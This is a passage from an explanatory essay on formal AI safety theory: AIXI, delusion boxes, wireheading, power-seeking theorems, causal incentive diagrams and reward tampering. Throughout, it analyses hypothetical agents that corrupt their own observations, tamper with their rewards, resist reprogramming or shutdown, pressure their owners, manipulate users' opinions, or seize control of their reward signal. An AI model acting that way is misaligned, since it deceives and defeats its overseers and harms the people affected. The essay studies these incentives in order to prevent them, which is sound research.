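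The engineers still have to foresee what belongs in the description. The shield's proof carries over to new controllers because it assumes nothing about them, so it can't help the engineers predict what a controller will do. If the controller's reward depends on the level sensor, it may score best by interfering with that sensor, which the shield also relies on. To anticipate this before anyone has built the controller, the engineers would need results about how reward-maximising controllers behave.

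## How can agents that nobody has built be analysed?

Long before anyone could build an orbital rocket, people could calculate how much of it would have to be fuel. Muehlhauser and Hibbard took calculations like this as their model for studying future AI systems.

### Calculating with machines that do not exist

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, named the method exploratory engineering. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes his description of it. Exploratory engineers do something like the first phase of ordinary design, when a team settles on a concept and checks that it could work. They stop before making the product because they want to learn what a later technology could produce. A single workable design is enough to set a lower bound on what future engineers will be able to do.

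Drexler's example is rocketry in the early twentieth century. People understood the physics of propulsion, but nobody had the combination of engineering expertise and metalworking needed to build large vehicles. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for how much speed a rocket gains if it expels gas at speed c while its mass falls from m₀ to m₁:

speed gained = c × ln(m₀/m₁)

Burning hydrogen with oxygen can give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, and a low orbit requires about 7.9. The ratio m₀/m₁ must therefore be at least e^(7.9/4.4), or about 6, so at least five sixths of the rocket's starting mass has to be fuel, even ignoring gravity and air resistance. The result holds whoever builds the rocket, as long as it has that exhaust speed and drops no empty tanks or other parts on the way up.

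The equation could not be used to predict when a satellite would fly, and the first one flew 54 years later. The economist Robin Hanson raises the same point in *My Critique Of Drexler*. He accepts that physical law permits the tiny factories Drexler described, but says we can infer little from this about how soon people will have them. He guessed one to three centuries.

*Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* lists several other precedents. In 1959 Richard Feynman argued that the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would fit on the head of a pin. He calculated that the text would have to shrink by a factor of 25,000. Each printed dot would then be about 32 atoms wide, which the laws of physics allow. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead. Alan Turing worked out what computers could and could not do several years before anyone built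 one.

Butler Lampson's 1973 work on the confinement problem is a closer precedent for AI safety than Feynman's or Tsiolkovsky's work, because it considered how a program might behave rather than what somebody could make. Lampson asked how to stop a program from leaking the data that a customer gives it to process. Blocking its access to files and messages isn't enough, because the program could still send signals by varying how heavily it uses the processor, which another program could measure.

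Muehlhauser and Hibbard admit that they push Drexler's term "a bit beyond" its original definition, which understates the difference. Drexler needs only one design that works, so he can choose one with thick walls and plenty of spare fuel, where small errors in his calculations won't matter. A prediction about how future AI systems will behave has to hold for whatever other people build, provided it meets the stated assumptions. The precedents are also all successes, so they don't show how often this kind of reasoning goes wrong.

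### AIXI

To derive how a class of agents would behave, we need an exact rule for how its members choose. Marcus Hutter's AIXI supplies one. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), write a general form of the rule, which in slightly simplified notation has three lines:

chosen action = the a with the highest V(h, a)

V(h, a) = Σₒ ρ(o | h, a) × V(h, a, o)

V(h) = w × u(h) + the highest V(h, a) over all actions a

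The symbols have the following meanings.

- h is the history, which lists every action and observation so far.
- a is an action the agent could take next, and o is an observation that might follow it.
- ρ(o | h, a) is the probability the agent gives to observing o if it takes action a after history h.
- u(h) is the utility of the history, a number from 0 to 1. For AIXI it is the latest reward.
- w is a weight that determines how much utility at that step counts, and so how far ahead the agent looks.
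- V is the value, meaning the total weighted utility that the agent expects from that point on.

In the second line, the agent averages over everything it might observe next. The third line defines V(h, a, o), the value of the resulting longer history. That line refers back to the second, so the calculation runs through every possible future until the weights reach zero. A chess program with unlimited computing power could play perfectly in the same way, by following every sequence of moves to its end.

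AIXI gets its probabilities from computer programs. Each program is a hypothesis about the whole environment, taking the agent's actions as input and printing observations. A program of n bits starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, and the agent discards any program whose output differs from what the agent has observed.

Suppose only two programs fit what the office robot has seen so far, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter one has four times the weight of the longer one, so the robot gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. The shorter one predicts a reward of 0.9 for mopping and 0.3 for waiting, while the longer one predicts 0.5 and 0.7. If the robot looks only one step ahead, mopping has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 and waiting has 0.38, so it mops. If it then receives 0.9, it discards the longer program.

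Nobody could build AIXI itself, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs and, due to the halting problem, no method can always tell whether a program that has printed nothing yet will ever print the right observation. Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore exclude the original AIXI from exploratory engineering and rely on variants that need only finite computation. One approximation of AIXI has learned to play Pac-Man. They acknowledge that some experts don't expect this work to lead to human-level AI, but they value AIXI as the first general model of intelligent behaviour specified completely enough to reason about formally.

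### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau add a delusion box to AIXI's world. The box sits between the environment and the agent, and can replace any observation with another. The cloth over the office robot's lens also changes what the agent observes, but in only one way. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action and a program for the box to run. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged.

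They compare four agents that use the same decision rule with different utilities.

| Agent | What gives it utility | How it could use the box | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its latest observation | Replace every reward with 1 | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show a goal has been reached | Show itself those observations | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Show itself something easy to predict | Yes |
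| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many hypotheses about the world as it can | None, since it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself | Not consistently |

The reward-seeker may not be sure that there is a box. Let p be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects without using the box if there is one. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 when the box exists and at least 0 when it doesn't, so the attempt is worth at least p. If it ignores the box, it gets r when the box exists and at most 1 when it doesn't, which is worth at most pr + (1 − p). Using the box is certain to be better when

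p > pr + 1 − p

which rearranges to p > 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects r = 0.5 from honest work will therefore use the box, at the latest, when it is 67% sure that the box exists. For r = 0.9 the figure is 91%.

These thresholds are high because the derivation assumes the worst case, in which an agent that tries to use a box that isn't there never gets any reward, while honest work would have earned it a perfect score. But a robot that reaches for a cloth and finds none can usually go back to mopping. Suppose it plans 1,000 steps ahead, a failed attempt uses up one step, and honest work earns r per step whether or not there is a box. Trying is worth 1000p + 999r(1 − p) and not trying is worth 1000r, so trying is better when p is above r/(1000 − 999r).

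| Reward from honest work (r) | Ring and Orseau's threshold | Threshold if a failed attempt costs one step in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 9% |

In both columns, an agent with a higher honest reward has to be more confident before it tries the box. Only an agent that already earns the maximum has nothing to gain from trying it.

The goal-seeker would use the box at even lower values of p, because Ring and Orseau halve the value of reaching the goal for every step it takes. If the robot needs 20 steps to clean the floor but only one to show itself a picture of a clean floor, using the box is better whenever p exceeds 2⁻¹⁹, or about one in half a million. The picture counts as success because the goal refers only to observations.

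The result about the prediction-seeker applies only to agents that act to make their own predictions come true. It doesn't apply to a language model when companies first train it to predict text, because that text already exists. The model can't choose what comes next, so it has no delusion box to use at that stage.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it is the only agent they analyse that behaves as designed. That is a reason to expect it to keep investigating the real world, but not to expect it to be safe, because a knowledge-seeking robot might learn more by taking the office apart than by cleaning it.

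### When others can alter the agent's code

So far, using the box has carried no risk for the agent. Ring and Orseau next store the agent's code inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it. They define a survival agent, which gets utility 1 while its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise, and ask when a reward-seeker would act the same way as the survival agent.

They work through a special case in which the agent's code can be either the original or that of a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to deliver a reward of 0. The original can use the box to give itself a reward of 1 at every step. The agent's reward is then 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is also when the survival agent's utility is 1. Two agents with the same utility, the same planning horizon and full knowledge of the environment make the same choices, except when actions are tied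 for best. The optimal reward-seeker therefore behaves like the survival agent.

In the office, a robot that has covered its lens already gets the maximum reward of 1 per step, so cleaner floors can't increase it. Suppose there is a 1% chance at each step that somebody reprograms the robot and its reward drops to 0 for good. Its expected total reward over 1,000 steps is then about 99. If it can cut that chance to 0.1% by locking the cupboard it stands in, the expected total rises to about 632. Protecting its code is the only way left to increase its total reward, and the main threat to that reward is the people who want it to go back to cleaning.

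The reward-seeker can also watch for such threats while it uses the box, because it needs to replace only the reward and can leave the rest of each observation unchanged. The goal-seeker and prediction-seeker have to replace what they see, which leaves them blind to danger. Ring and Orseau think the goal-seeker might first make itself safe, for example by hiding or removing threats, and then use the box. The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, because it needs to remain intelligent to learn, but survival alone doesn't satisfy it.

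The result depends on what the agent expects to receive after its code changes. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. In AIXI's mathematics, death has the same effect on the agent's choices as receiving a reward of 0 for ever. The paper proves that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are always negative.

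We need to know a reward-maximising agent's reward scale, and what happens to its reward when it stops, before we can conclude that it will protect itself. For example, a robot that receives a reward of 0.9 per step for 100 more steps expects a total of 90, which beats the 0 it would get by switching itself off. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, the robot expects −10 from continuing, so switching off is better. A designer could easily overlook this effect, because subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that will run for a fixed time whatever it does.

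Martin and colleagues also find that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on its present course falls towards zero over time, however dangerous that course is, because AIXI learns only from steps it survived. But it may continue to predict that some course it hasn't tried would kill it.

There is some dispute about whether this mathematics describes death. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. Martin and colleagues, including Hutter, treat the missing probability as the chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that they know of no strong argument for doing so, and that it is as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next.

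### Utility based on a model of the world

Reward-seekers use the box because their utility depends on an observation that the box can change. Hibbard's remedy, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), is to define utility in terms of the agent's model of what lies behind its observations. The agent learns a model q from its history h. The model has internal states, and z is one possible record of those states over time. The agent can't observe z directly, so it averages over the possibilities:

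u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Suppose the office robot's model has one variable for the dirt on the floor and another for the camera image, and the robot's utility depends on the dirt. The model predicts that if the robot hangs the cloth, the image will be white and the floor will keep getting dirtier. Hanging the cloth therefore has low utility.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard give three conditions for this to work. The agent must know something about its environment in advance, it must use a utility function instead of a reward, and that function must refer to the agent's own model. The first condition is the hardest to meet. If the robot learns its own model, none of the model's variables is labelled "dirt", so the designers have to specify in advance how to find the one that represents it.

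The model must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) replies that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler problems than self-delusion. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. But some errors cause no trouble until the agent finds a delusion box. A robot whose model treats "clean floor" and "white image" as the same thing would clean perfectly well for years, as long as it had no white cloth to put over its camera.

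### Learning what people value

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey argued that an agent that depends on people for its rewards would try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism. He proposed agents that are unsure which utility function is right and learn about it from evidence. To value an action, such an agent considers each possible future and averages its utility over all the candidate functions, weighting each function by how probable it would be given the evidence in that future.

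Suppose the office robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want clean floors or to want it to stand still. Doing what he wants is worth 0.9 if that is cleaning and 1 if it is standing still, and doing the other is worth 0. If the robot asks him and does what he says, it can expect 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. It could also pester him until he says "just stand still". If the designers' rule treats any such statement as proof of what he wants, the robot then expects 1 from standing still, so pestering is the better plan. If the rule ignores statements made under pressure, the probabilities stay at one half each, and standing still after pestering is worth only 0.5.

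Whether Dewey's remedy works therefore depends on what the designers count as evidence. The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* reports Dewey's condition that the agent can't deliberately make one utility function more probable if the probabilities over utility functions are well behaved. The post adds that an agent which starts with one utility function and a set of rules for revising it may still drift into something like wireheading. Dewey's designers have to specify how a machine could tell what people value, including when people have been pressured or misled, even though they don't have to specify the values themselves.

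### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) leaves the reward in place and makes the agent wary of anything new. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward of −L is possible, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore believes that an unfamiliar plan could gain it little and lose it a great deal.

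At each step, the agent calculates the value it expects from continuing to maximise reward, on a scale where 1 is the best possible. If this is −1 or less, a trusted mentor (a person or another program) chooses the action instead. If the agent assigns probability q to receiving −L from now on, its expected value is at most (1 − q) − qL, which is −1 or less once q reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 1,999, the agent hands over control if it assigns this outcome a probability of just 0.1%.

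New events carry such a chance because the agent, like AIXI, considers every program. For any event that hasn't happened yet, such as something covering the lens, some programs match all of the agent's experience so far but give −L for ever once the event occurs. The agent can't rule these programs out from experience, and it gives them more weight if the event has a short description.

The first guarantee Ebtekar and Cohen prove is that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. A mentor takes over for a while at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from it. Over T steps, the number at which the agent falls clearly short grows roughly as T^(2/3), so a thousand times as many steps bring only about a hundred times as many shortfalls.

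The second guarantee concerns safety. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises a given event. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent never causes the event until one of its mentors has done so. The guarantee covers every event that is simple enough, so nobody has to tell the agent what the event is. This avoids part of the problem of specifying harm, because the designers needn't think of the cloth in advance, as long as "the lens is covered" has a short description and the mentors never cover it.

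However, increasing L strengthens one guarantee but weakens the other. Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the L needed to cover it. Ebtekar and Cohen's bound on the agent's total squared shortfall includes the term 6(L + 1)² × T^(2/3). The total can't exceed T, because no single shortfall is greater than 1, so the bound is informative only if T is larger than 216(L + 1)⁶. For L = 1,000, which covers events only up to about ten bits with C included, that is more than 10²⁰ steps, or trillions of years at one step per second. The agent might do much better than this bound, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

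Ebtekar and Cohen discuss several other limits. Their agent is not computable, and they have not tested an approximation. It avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, so it may never achieve a result that its mentors can't. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

### What holds for agents with limited computing power

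Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. The results differ in strength. The reward-seeker's threshold follows from a few lines of algebra. The claim about the knowledge-seeker concerns a version that already knows its environment, and Ring and Orseau only expect the learning version to behave similarly. The equivalence with the survival agent covers a special case, and they assert a more general meaning without proving it. Fourteen years after their paper, Wyeth and Hutter wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody before them had rigorously defined AIXI-like agents with general utility functions.

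Ring and Orseau also don't assume their agents are computable. They explain that only an incomputable agent can be guaranteed to find the best strategy, and that such a guarantee helps show the limits of computable agents. Muehlhauser and Hibbard, however, write that the results they describe do not depend on infinite computation.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard are right about the reward-seeker's choice. The derivation compares only two plans, which takes simple arithmetic. Any agent will use the box if it chooses the plan with the higher predicted reward, has the box among its options and gives the box a high enough probability. Hibbard later adapted his own remedy to finite agents in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). The environment models in that version use finite memory, and their loops repeat a number of times that is fixed before they start, so every model finishes running.

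Limited computing power has more effect on whether an agent meets those conditions. Ring and Orseau assume that their learning agents have already explored enough to give the box whatever probability the argument requires. A real robot may never discover that it can reach its lens. It may also act out of habits formed in training, without predicting rewards. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained systems behave like reward-seekers.

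The survival result relies more heavily on idealisation. The agent's code is stored in the environment, but an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs it, so nobody can slow that computer down or unplug it as they could a real robot's. The incentive doesn't depend on such a computer. A robot with limited computing power would also have a reason to protect its code if it predicted a high reward for keeping the code and none for losing it, but it isn't guaranteed to work out how. Martin and colleagues warn that computable agents may differ from theirs in ways their analysis leaves out.

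The office robot's planning horizon is one such difference. If cleaning earns it 9 per step, covering the lens yields more total reward only over more than 50 steps, so a robot that plans 40 steps ahead leaves the lens uncovered and one that plans 60 steps ahead covers it. Tests of the first robot would not reveal that the second would cover the lens, but engineers who knew the rewards and the planning horizon could predict it before anyone built the second.

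## What do theorems about broader classes of agents predict?

AIXI has to consider every possible computer program, which no real machine can do. Later theorems cover agents that face only a limited number of situations, and some also cover agents that choose badly. One line of research concerns what an agent is likely to do if nobody knows its goal. In another, researchers start from a known objective and work out which things the agent could benefit from influencing. A theorem from 2025 concerns what an agent must know, rather than what it wants.

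### Counting goals

The work on unknown goals grew out of an informal argument in Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. For example, a robot whose goal is to clean floors can't clean while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on. A robot whose goal is to make floors dirty has the same reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that the same intermediate steps are useful for a wide range of final goals.

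The informal argument is hard to apply without exact definitions. Omohundro expected almost all such systems to guard against corruption of whatever measures their success, but Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker corrupts its own observations. This is because Omohundro's agent judges a plan by whether it serves the agent's present goal, while the reward-seeker judges a plan by the reward reading it will get.

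In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of the argument into theorems. They assume that the world has a finite number of states, that each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities, and that the agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent follows the best plan for that function.

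Suppose the office robot stands between two doors. The first leads to a cupboard where somebody will switch it off for good. The second leads to a kitchen, a library and a lobby, and the robot can settle in any of them. It looks so far ahead that only its final state matters. We don't know what it values, so we draw the values of the four outcomes independently from one continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, and the robot takes the second door with probability 3/4.

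The theorem doesn't depend on that distribution. Any four different values, such as 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and the cupboard gets the highest value in only 6 of them. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour one action over another when, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second.

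They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)] over possible reward functions

Here V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent could collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can no longer affect that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best of k outcomes is worth k/(k + 1) on average. For a robot that looks very far ahead, the cupboard therefore has a power of 1/2 and the room behind the second door has a power of 3/4.

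Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man, where a player who dies can reach only one final state and a player who stays alive can still reach thousands. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score. But the result holds only if the agent cares enough about later rewards. If the robot cared only about the next step, it would compare the cupboard with the first room behind the other door, and each would be better under half of the reward functions.

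The theorem also requires each action to cut off the outcomes the other leads to. Suppose instead that a long route leads to the kitchen, the library and the lobby, while a short one leads only to the kitchen and the library. The long route leads to a state with more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But a robot that values only its final room, and prefers to arrive sooner, takes the short route whenever the best room is the kitchen or the library, which is two thirds of the time. Turner and colleagues give an example with the same numbers to show that seeking power can be a detour.

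### Agents that choose imperfectly

Real agents rarely find the best possible plan. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption that they do with a much weaker one. It treats an agent's way of choosing as a rule with adjustable settings, which could be a reward function or just a number. The rule is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if rearranging the settings can turn any choice of A into a choice of B. If each setting that leads to A can be rearranged into n different settings that lead to B, and no two A settings can be rearranged into the same B setting, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

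In the paper's version of Pac-Man, the player can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, a player that picks the best one dies in two of the six orders. The same reasoning covers a player that reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only on a 1, although that player values nothing. It doesn't cover a player that dies whatever its settings are.

Turner and Tadepalli use the game *Montezuma's Revenge* to argue that better learning algorithms are easier to retarget. An older algorithm, DQN, never trained an agent that could leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could send its agents elsewhere. An algorithm that explores further can find a key in the first room and a sword beyond it. Its agent stays in the room if the key is worth more, but leaves to fetch the sword if the designers swap the two rewards, so at least half of the ways to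 assign the rewards make this agent leave.

If they are right, we can learn little about a stronger agent from a weak one that was trained in the same way and never resists shutdown, because the weak one may be unable to carry out any plan that involves resisting. This part of their argument is speculation, as they acknowledge. They also list cases in which their results don't apply or give less cause for concern. For example, they are less worried about a system that people can retarget only between immediate actions, not between final outcomes, though they expect such a system to be less useful.

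### Do the counts predict behaviour?

Turner has been careful about what his theorems show. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a post about his early results, he softened his claims and admitted that one relationship he had proved was somewhat tautological. The 2019 paper states that it doesn't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. It adds that designers try to choose good reward functions, so a typical rearrangement may be a poor guide to the functions people use. It only conjectures that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. An agent can gain power without taking anything from anyone, as the office robot does by keeping three rooms open.

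In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random but finds much weaker tendencies. In any single decision, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. This is consistent with the count of 3/4. The robot is as likely to prefer the cupboard to the kitchen as the reverse, and it prefers staying on more often only because staying on offers three rooms and the alternative is one cupboard.

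Gallow does find some biases when there are at least three acts to choose from. Suppose one act has a certain outcome, and each of two others is a coin toss between two further outcomes. If we draw the value of every outcome from the same normal distribution, the certain act is best about 37% of the time and each gamble about 32%, because a gamble's value is the average of two outcomes' values, which is less likely to be extremely high. Agents with random desires therefore lean towards acts that leave less to chance. But this bias might favour shutdown, because a new and disruptive agent may make the future less certain by surviving.

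When decisions come in sequence, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later, which agrees with Turner's result about forks. He also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires unchanged, as Omohundro expected. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources, and concludes that the biases he does find at best weakly support fears of catastrophe.

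Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the usefulness of power from the willingness to pursue it regardless of the consequences. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Thorstad points out that the theorems show that agents with most reward functions would avoid shutdown. To predict a catastrophe, they would instead have to show that AI systems will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

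His most damaging objection is about how we count outcomes. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. The table applies this to the office robot, assuming that the robot can settle in any of the states and that each has a different value.

| How we describe the choice | States after the first door | States after the second door | Share of rearrangements that favour the second door |
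|---|---|---|---|
| One "off" state, three rooms | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Nine Dreamland states, three rooms | 9 | 3 | 25% |
| One "off" state, 999 arrangements of the office | 1 | 999 | 99.9% |

If the theorem does predict behaviour, we can solve the problem by giving the robot a Dreamland. If instead a clever robot would see that counting nine sheep is much like counting ten, and so value all the Dreamland states alike, then the number of states doesn't determine what it will do. The original argument that the robot would avoid shutdown relied on that number.

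The theorem can be partly defended. People usually give robots goals that depend on how an office is arranged but not on what happens inside a machine that is doing nothing useful. For such goals, it makes sense to count shutdown as one outcome and the arrangements of the office as many. But this defence requires some knowledge of the goals, and the counting argument was supposed to work without it.

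Thorstad also objects that a particular robot maximises its own reward function, not rearrangements of it. The share of rearrangements that favour the second door helps us predict what this robot will do only if training was about equally likely to give it each of them.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney sees some truth in the claim that agents tend to find power useful, but thinks it often doesn't help us predict what they will do, because in many situations we can't rank their options by power. For example, a robot might have to choose between a key to the storeroom and a larger battery, each of which lets it do things the other doesn't. The claim helps more with prediction when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal.

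### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, had already considered how training narrows down the possible goals. They look at every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. These functions can reward different behaviour in situations that never came up in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, developers trained an agent on levels that always had a coin at the far end. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted its training. When the developers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

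Suppose the engineers trained the office robot on the ground floor and then move it upstairs for good, where it can choose between shutdown and three rooms. It gets a reward of x once for shutdown, or a reward of y each time it visits one of the rooms. After discounting, repeated visits to that room are worth vy in total, where v is more than 1. The robot accepts shutdown only if x is at least vy, which makes x greater than y when the rewards are positive. If we swap the two rewards, visiting the room is worth vx, which is more than the y it would get from shutdown, so the robot refuses.

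The swap changes nothing on the ground floor, so both reward functions fit the training equally well. Each of the three rooms allows a different swap, so at least three quarters of the functions that fit the training make the robot avoid shutdown. With n rooms, the share is at least n/(n + 1).

This answers the objection that training never picks goals at random from all possible goals. But Krakovna and Kramar still assume that training picks at random from the goals consistent with it. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that it values the distant future highly, and that it can't return to any state it saw in training. The last assumption is unrealistic for most robots, because an upstairs corridor looks much like a downstairs one, and training may favour goals that treat the two alike.

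Krakovna and Kramar's result also depends on the assumption that no reward is negative. Martin and colleagues' work on death showed that an agent whose rewards are always negative has a reason to shut down. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions and ask for research on how likely they are to hold.

### Incentives in a diagram

If we know an agent's objective, we don't have to count possible goals. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) represents the agent's situation as a graph. One node stands for the agent's decision, another for its objective, and the others for things in the world. An arrow into the decision shows what the agent knows when it decides, and any other arrow shows that one node directly affects another. Engineers can use the graph to work out which things the agent might benefit from observing or controlling.

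Under the 2019 method, an agent had an incentive to control something whenever it would do better if it could set that thing at will. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that this includes things the agent has no way to bring about. For example, a system that recommends posts might get more clicks if it could choose what its users believed before they first visited the site, but it can't change those earlier beliefs.

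*Agent Incentives* (2021), by Everitt and colleagues, therefore uses a narrower idea, the instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive for a variable if it can do better on its objective by using its decision to change that variable. For a single decision, the incentive is possible only if a path of arrows in the causal diagram runs from the decision, through the variable, to the objective.

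Suppose the objective of a recommender system is the number of clicks. The posts it shows affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. The second path is

posts shown → user's later opinions → clicks

so the system may have an incentive to change the user's opinions. Suppose moderate posts get 5 clicks a day. Extreme posts get 3 a day for the first ten days and then, once the user has come to agree with them, 9 a day. Over 30 days, moderate posts get 150 clicks and extreme posts get 30 + 180 = 210. A system that plans for the whole month and knows these figures will show the extreme posts.

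The designers can remove the incentive by changing the objective to the clicks predicted from the user's original opinions. The extreme posts then score 3 a day for all 30 days, or 90, and the moderate posts still score 150. The user's later opinions no longer affect the objective, so no path to it runs through them, and the system has no incentive to change them, however capable it is.

But the system may still change people's opinions by accident. If a user's original opinions already favoured extreme posts, the new objective would favour them too, and those posts might make the user more extreme. The path can also return if the designers update their record of the user's "original" opinions every week, because the posts shown this week will then affect next week's predictions.

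Even when a path exists, the incentive may be absent, for instance if the posts barely affect opinions or the changed opinions don't lead to more clicks. The diagram therefore works best for ruling incentives out. It must be complete to do this, and *Agent Incentives* shows that leaving out a single arrow can hide an incentive. Engineers who don't know that opinions affect clicks would draw no arrow between them and wrongly conclude that the system has no reason to change opinions. Formal verification has the same difficulty with its model of the world, though a diagram needs much less detail because the rule uses only the arrows, not the numbers.

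### Tampering with the reward

Researchers have also applied the diagrams to reward tampering. Suppose the office robot can edit the program that calculates its reward. If it judges plans by the total that program will output, the diagram has a path from its decision, through the edited program, to its objective. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that the agent should instead predict each plan's outcome and score it with its current reward program. The robot then gains nothing by editing the program to output 10 for every floor, because its current program gives dirty floors a low score.

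This change makes the robot behave more like Omohundro's agent and gives it one of the same drawbacks. If the robot foresees that a new program would make it stop cleaning, its present program gives it a reason to prevent the edit, even if its designers want the edit made. The change also doesn't stop the robot from hanging a cloth over its lens if the present program scores camera images. Preventing that would require something like Hibbard's model-based utility.

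*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that has to learn what its goal is. Suppose the office manager inspects the floor every evening and types in a score, which a cable carries to the robot. Everything the robot has seen fits two hypotheses: its goal could be whatever impresses the manager, or it could be the number that arrives through the cable. The robot can test them by altering the number once while the floor is dirty. If it receives a 1, that contradicts the first hypothesis and fits the second.

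The argument for expecting such an agent to interfere with its reward depends on six assumptions, which are as follows in simplified form.

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its unknown environment.
2. When it is uncertain, it will probably weigh the costs and benefits of learning more and act rationally on the result.
3. It probably has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the signal itself.
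4. The experiment that separates the two hypotheses costs little, whichever of them is true.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four lead the agent to test the signal and then to value it. The fifth suggests that the agent can find some way to take control of the signal, and the sixth that people who try to stop it will probably fail. Even after it took control, there would always be some chance that a person or an accident would interrupt the signal, and the agent could use more energy and materials to reduce that chance. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the conclusion that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave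 them none for growing food.

Some of the assumptions are easier to accept than others. The first is close to a definition of "advanced". The third is much less certain, because it depends on which hypotheses a training method favours, and nobody has derived which ones those are for large neural networks. The fifth depends on which actions are available to the agent. A robot that can only turn left and right may have no way to reach the cable, however clever it is.

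Designers can avoid the conclusion by building agents that don't fit the assumptions. Cohen and colleagues discuss several such designs and their concerns about each. An agent could plan only a short way ahead, so that it would never benefit within that time from taking control of its reward. It could imitate people instead of maximising anything, or avoid risks, as the agent with "golden handcuffs" does. In quantilisation, the agent chooses at random from, say, the best tenth of the actions a person might take, which makes bizarre plans unlikely.

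### What a competent agent must know

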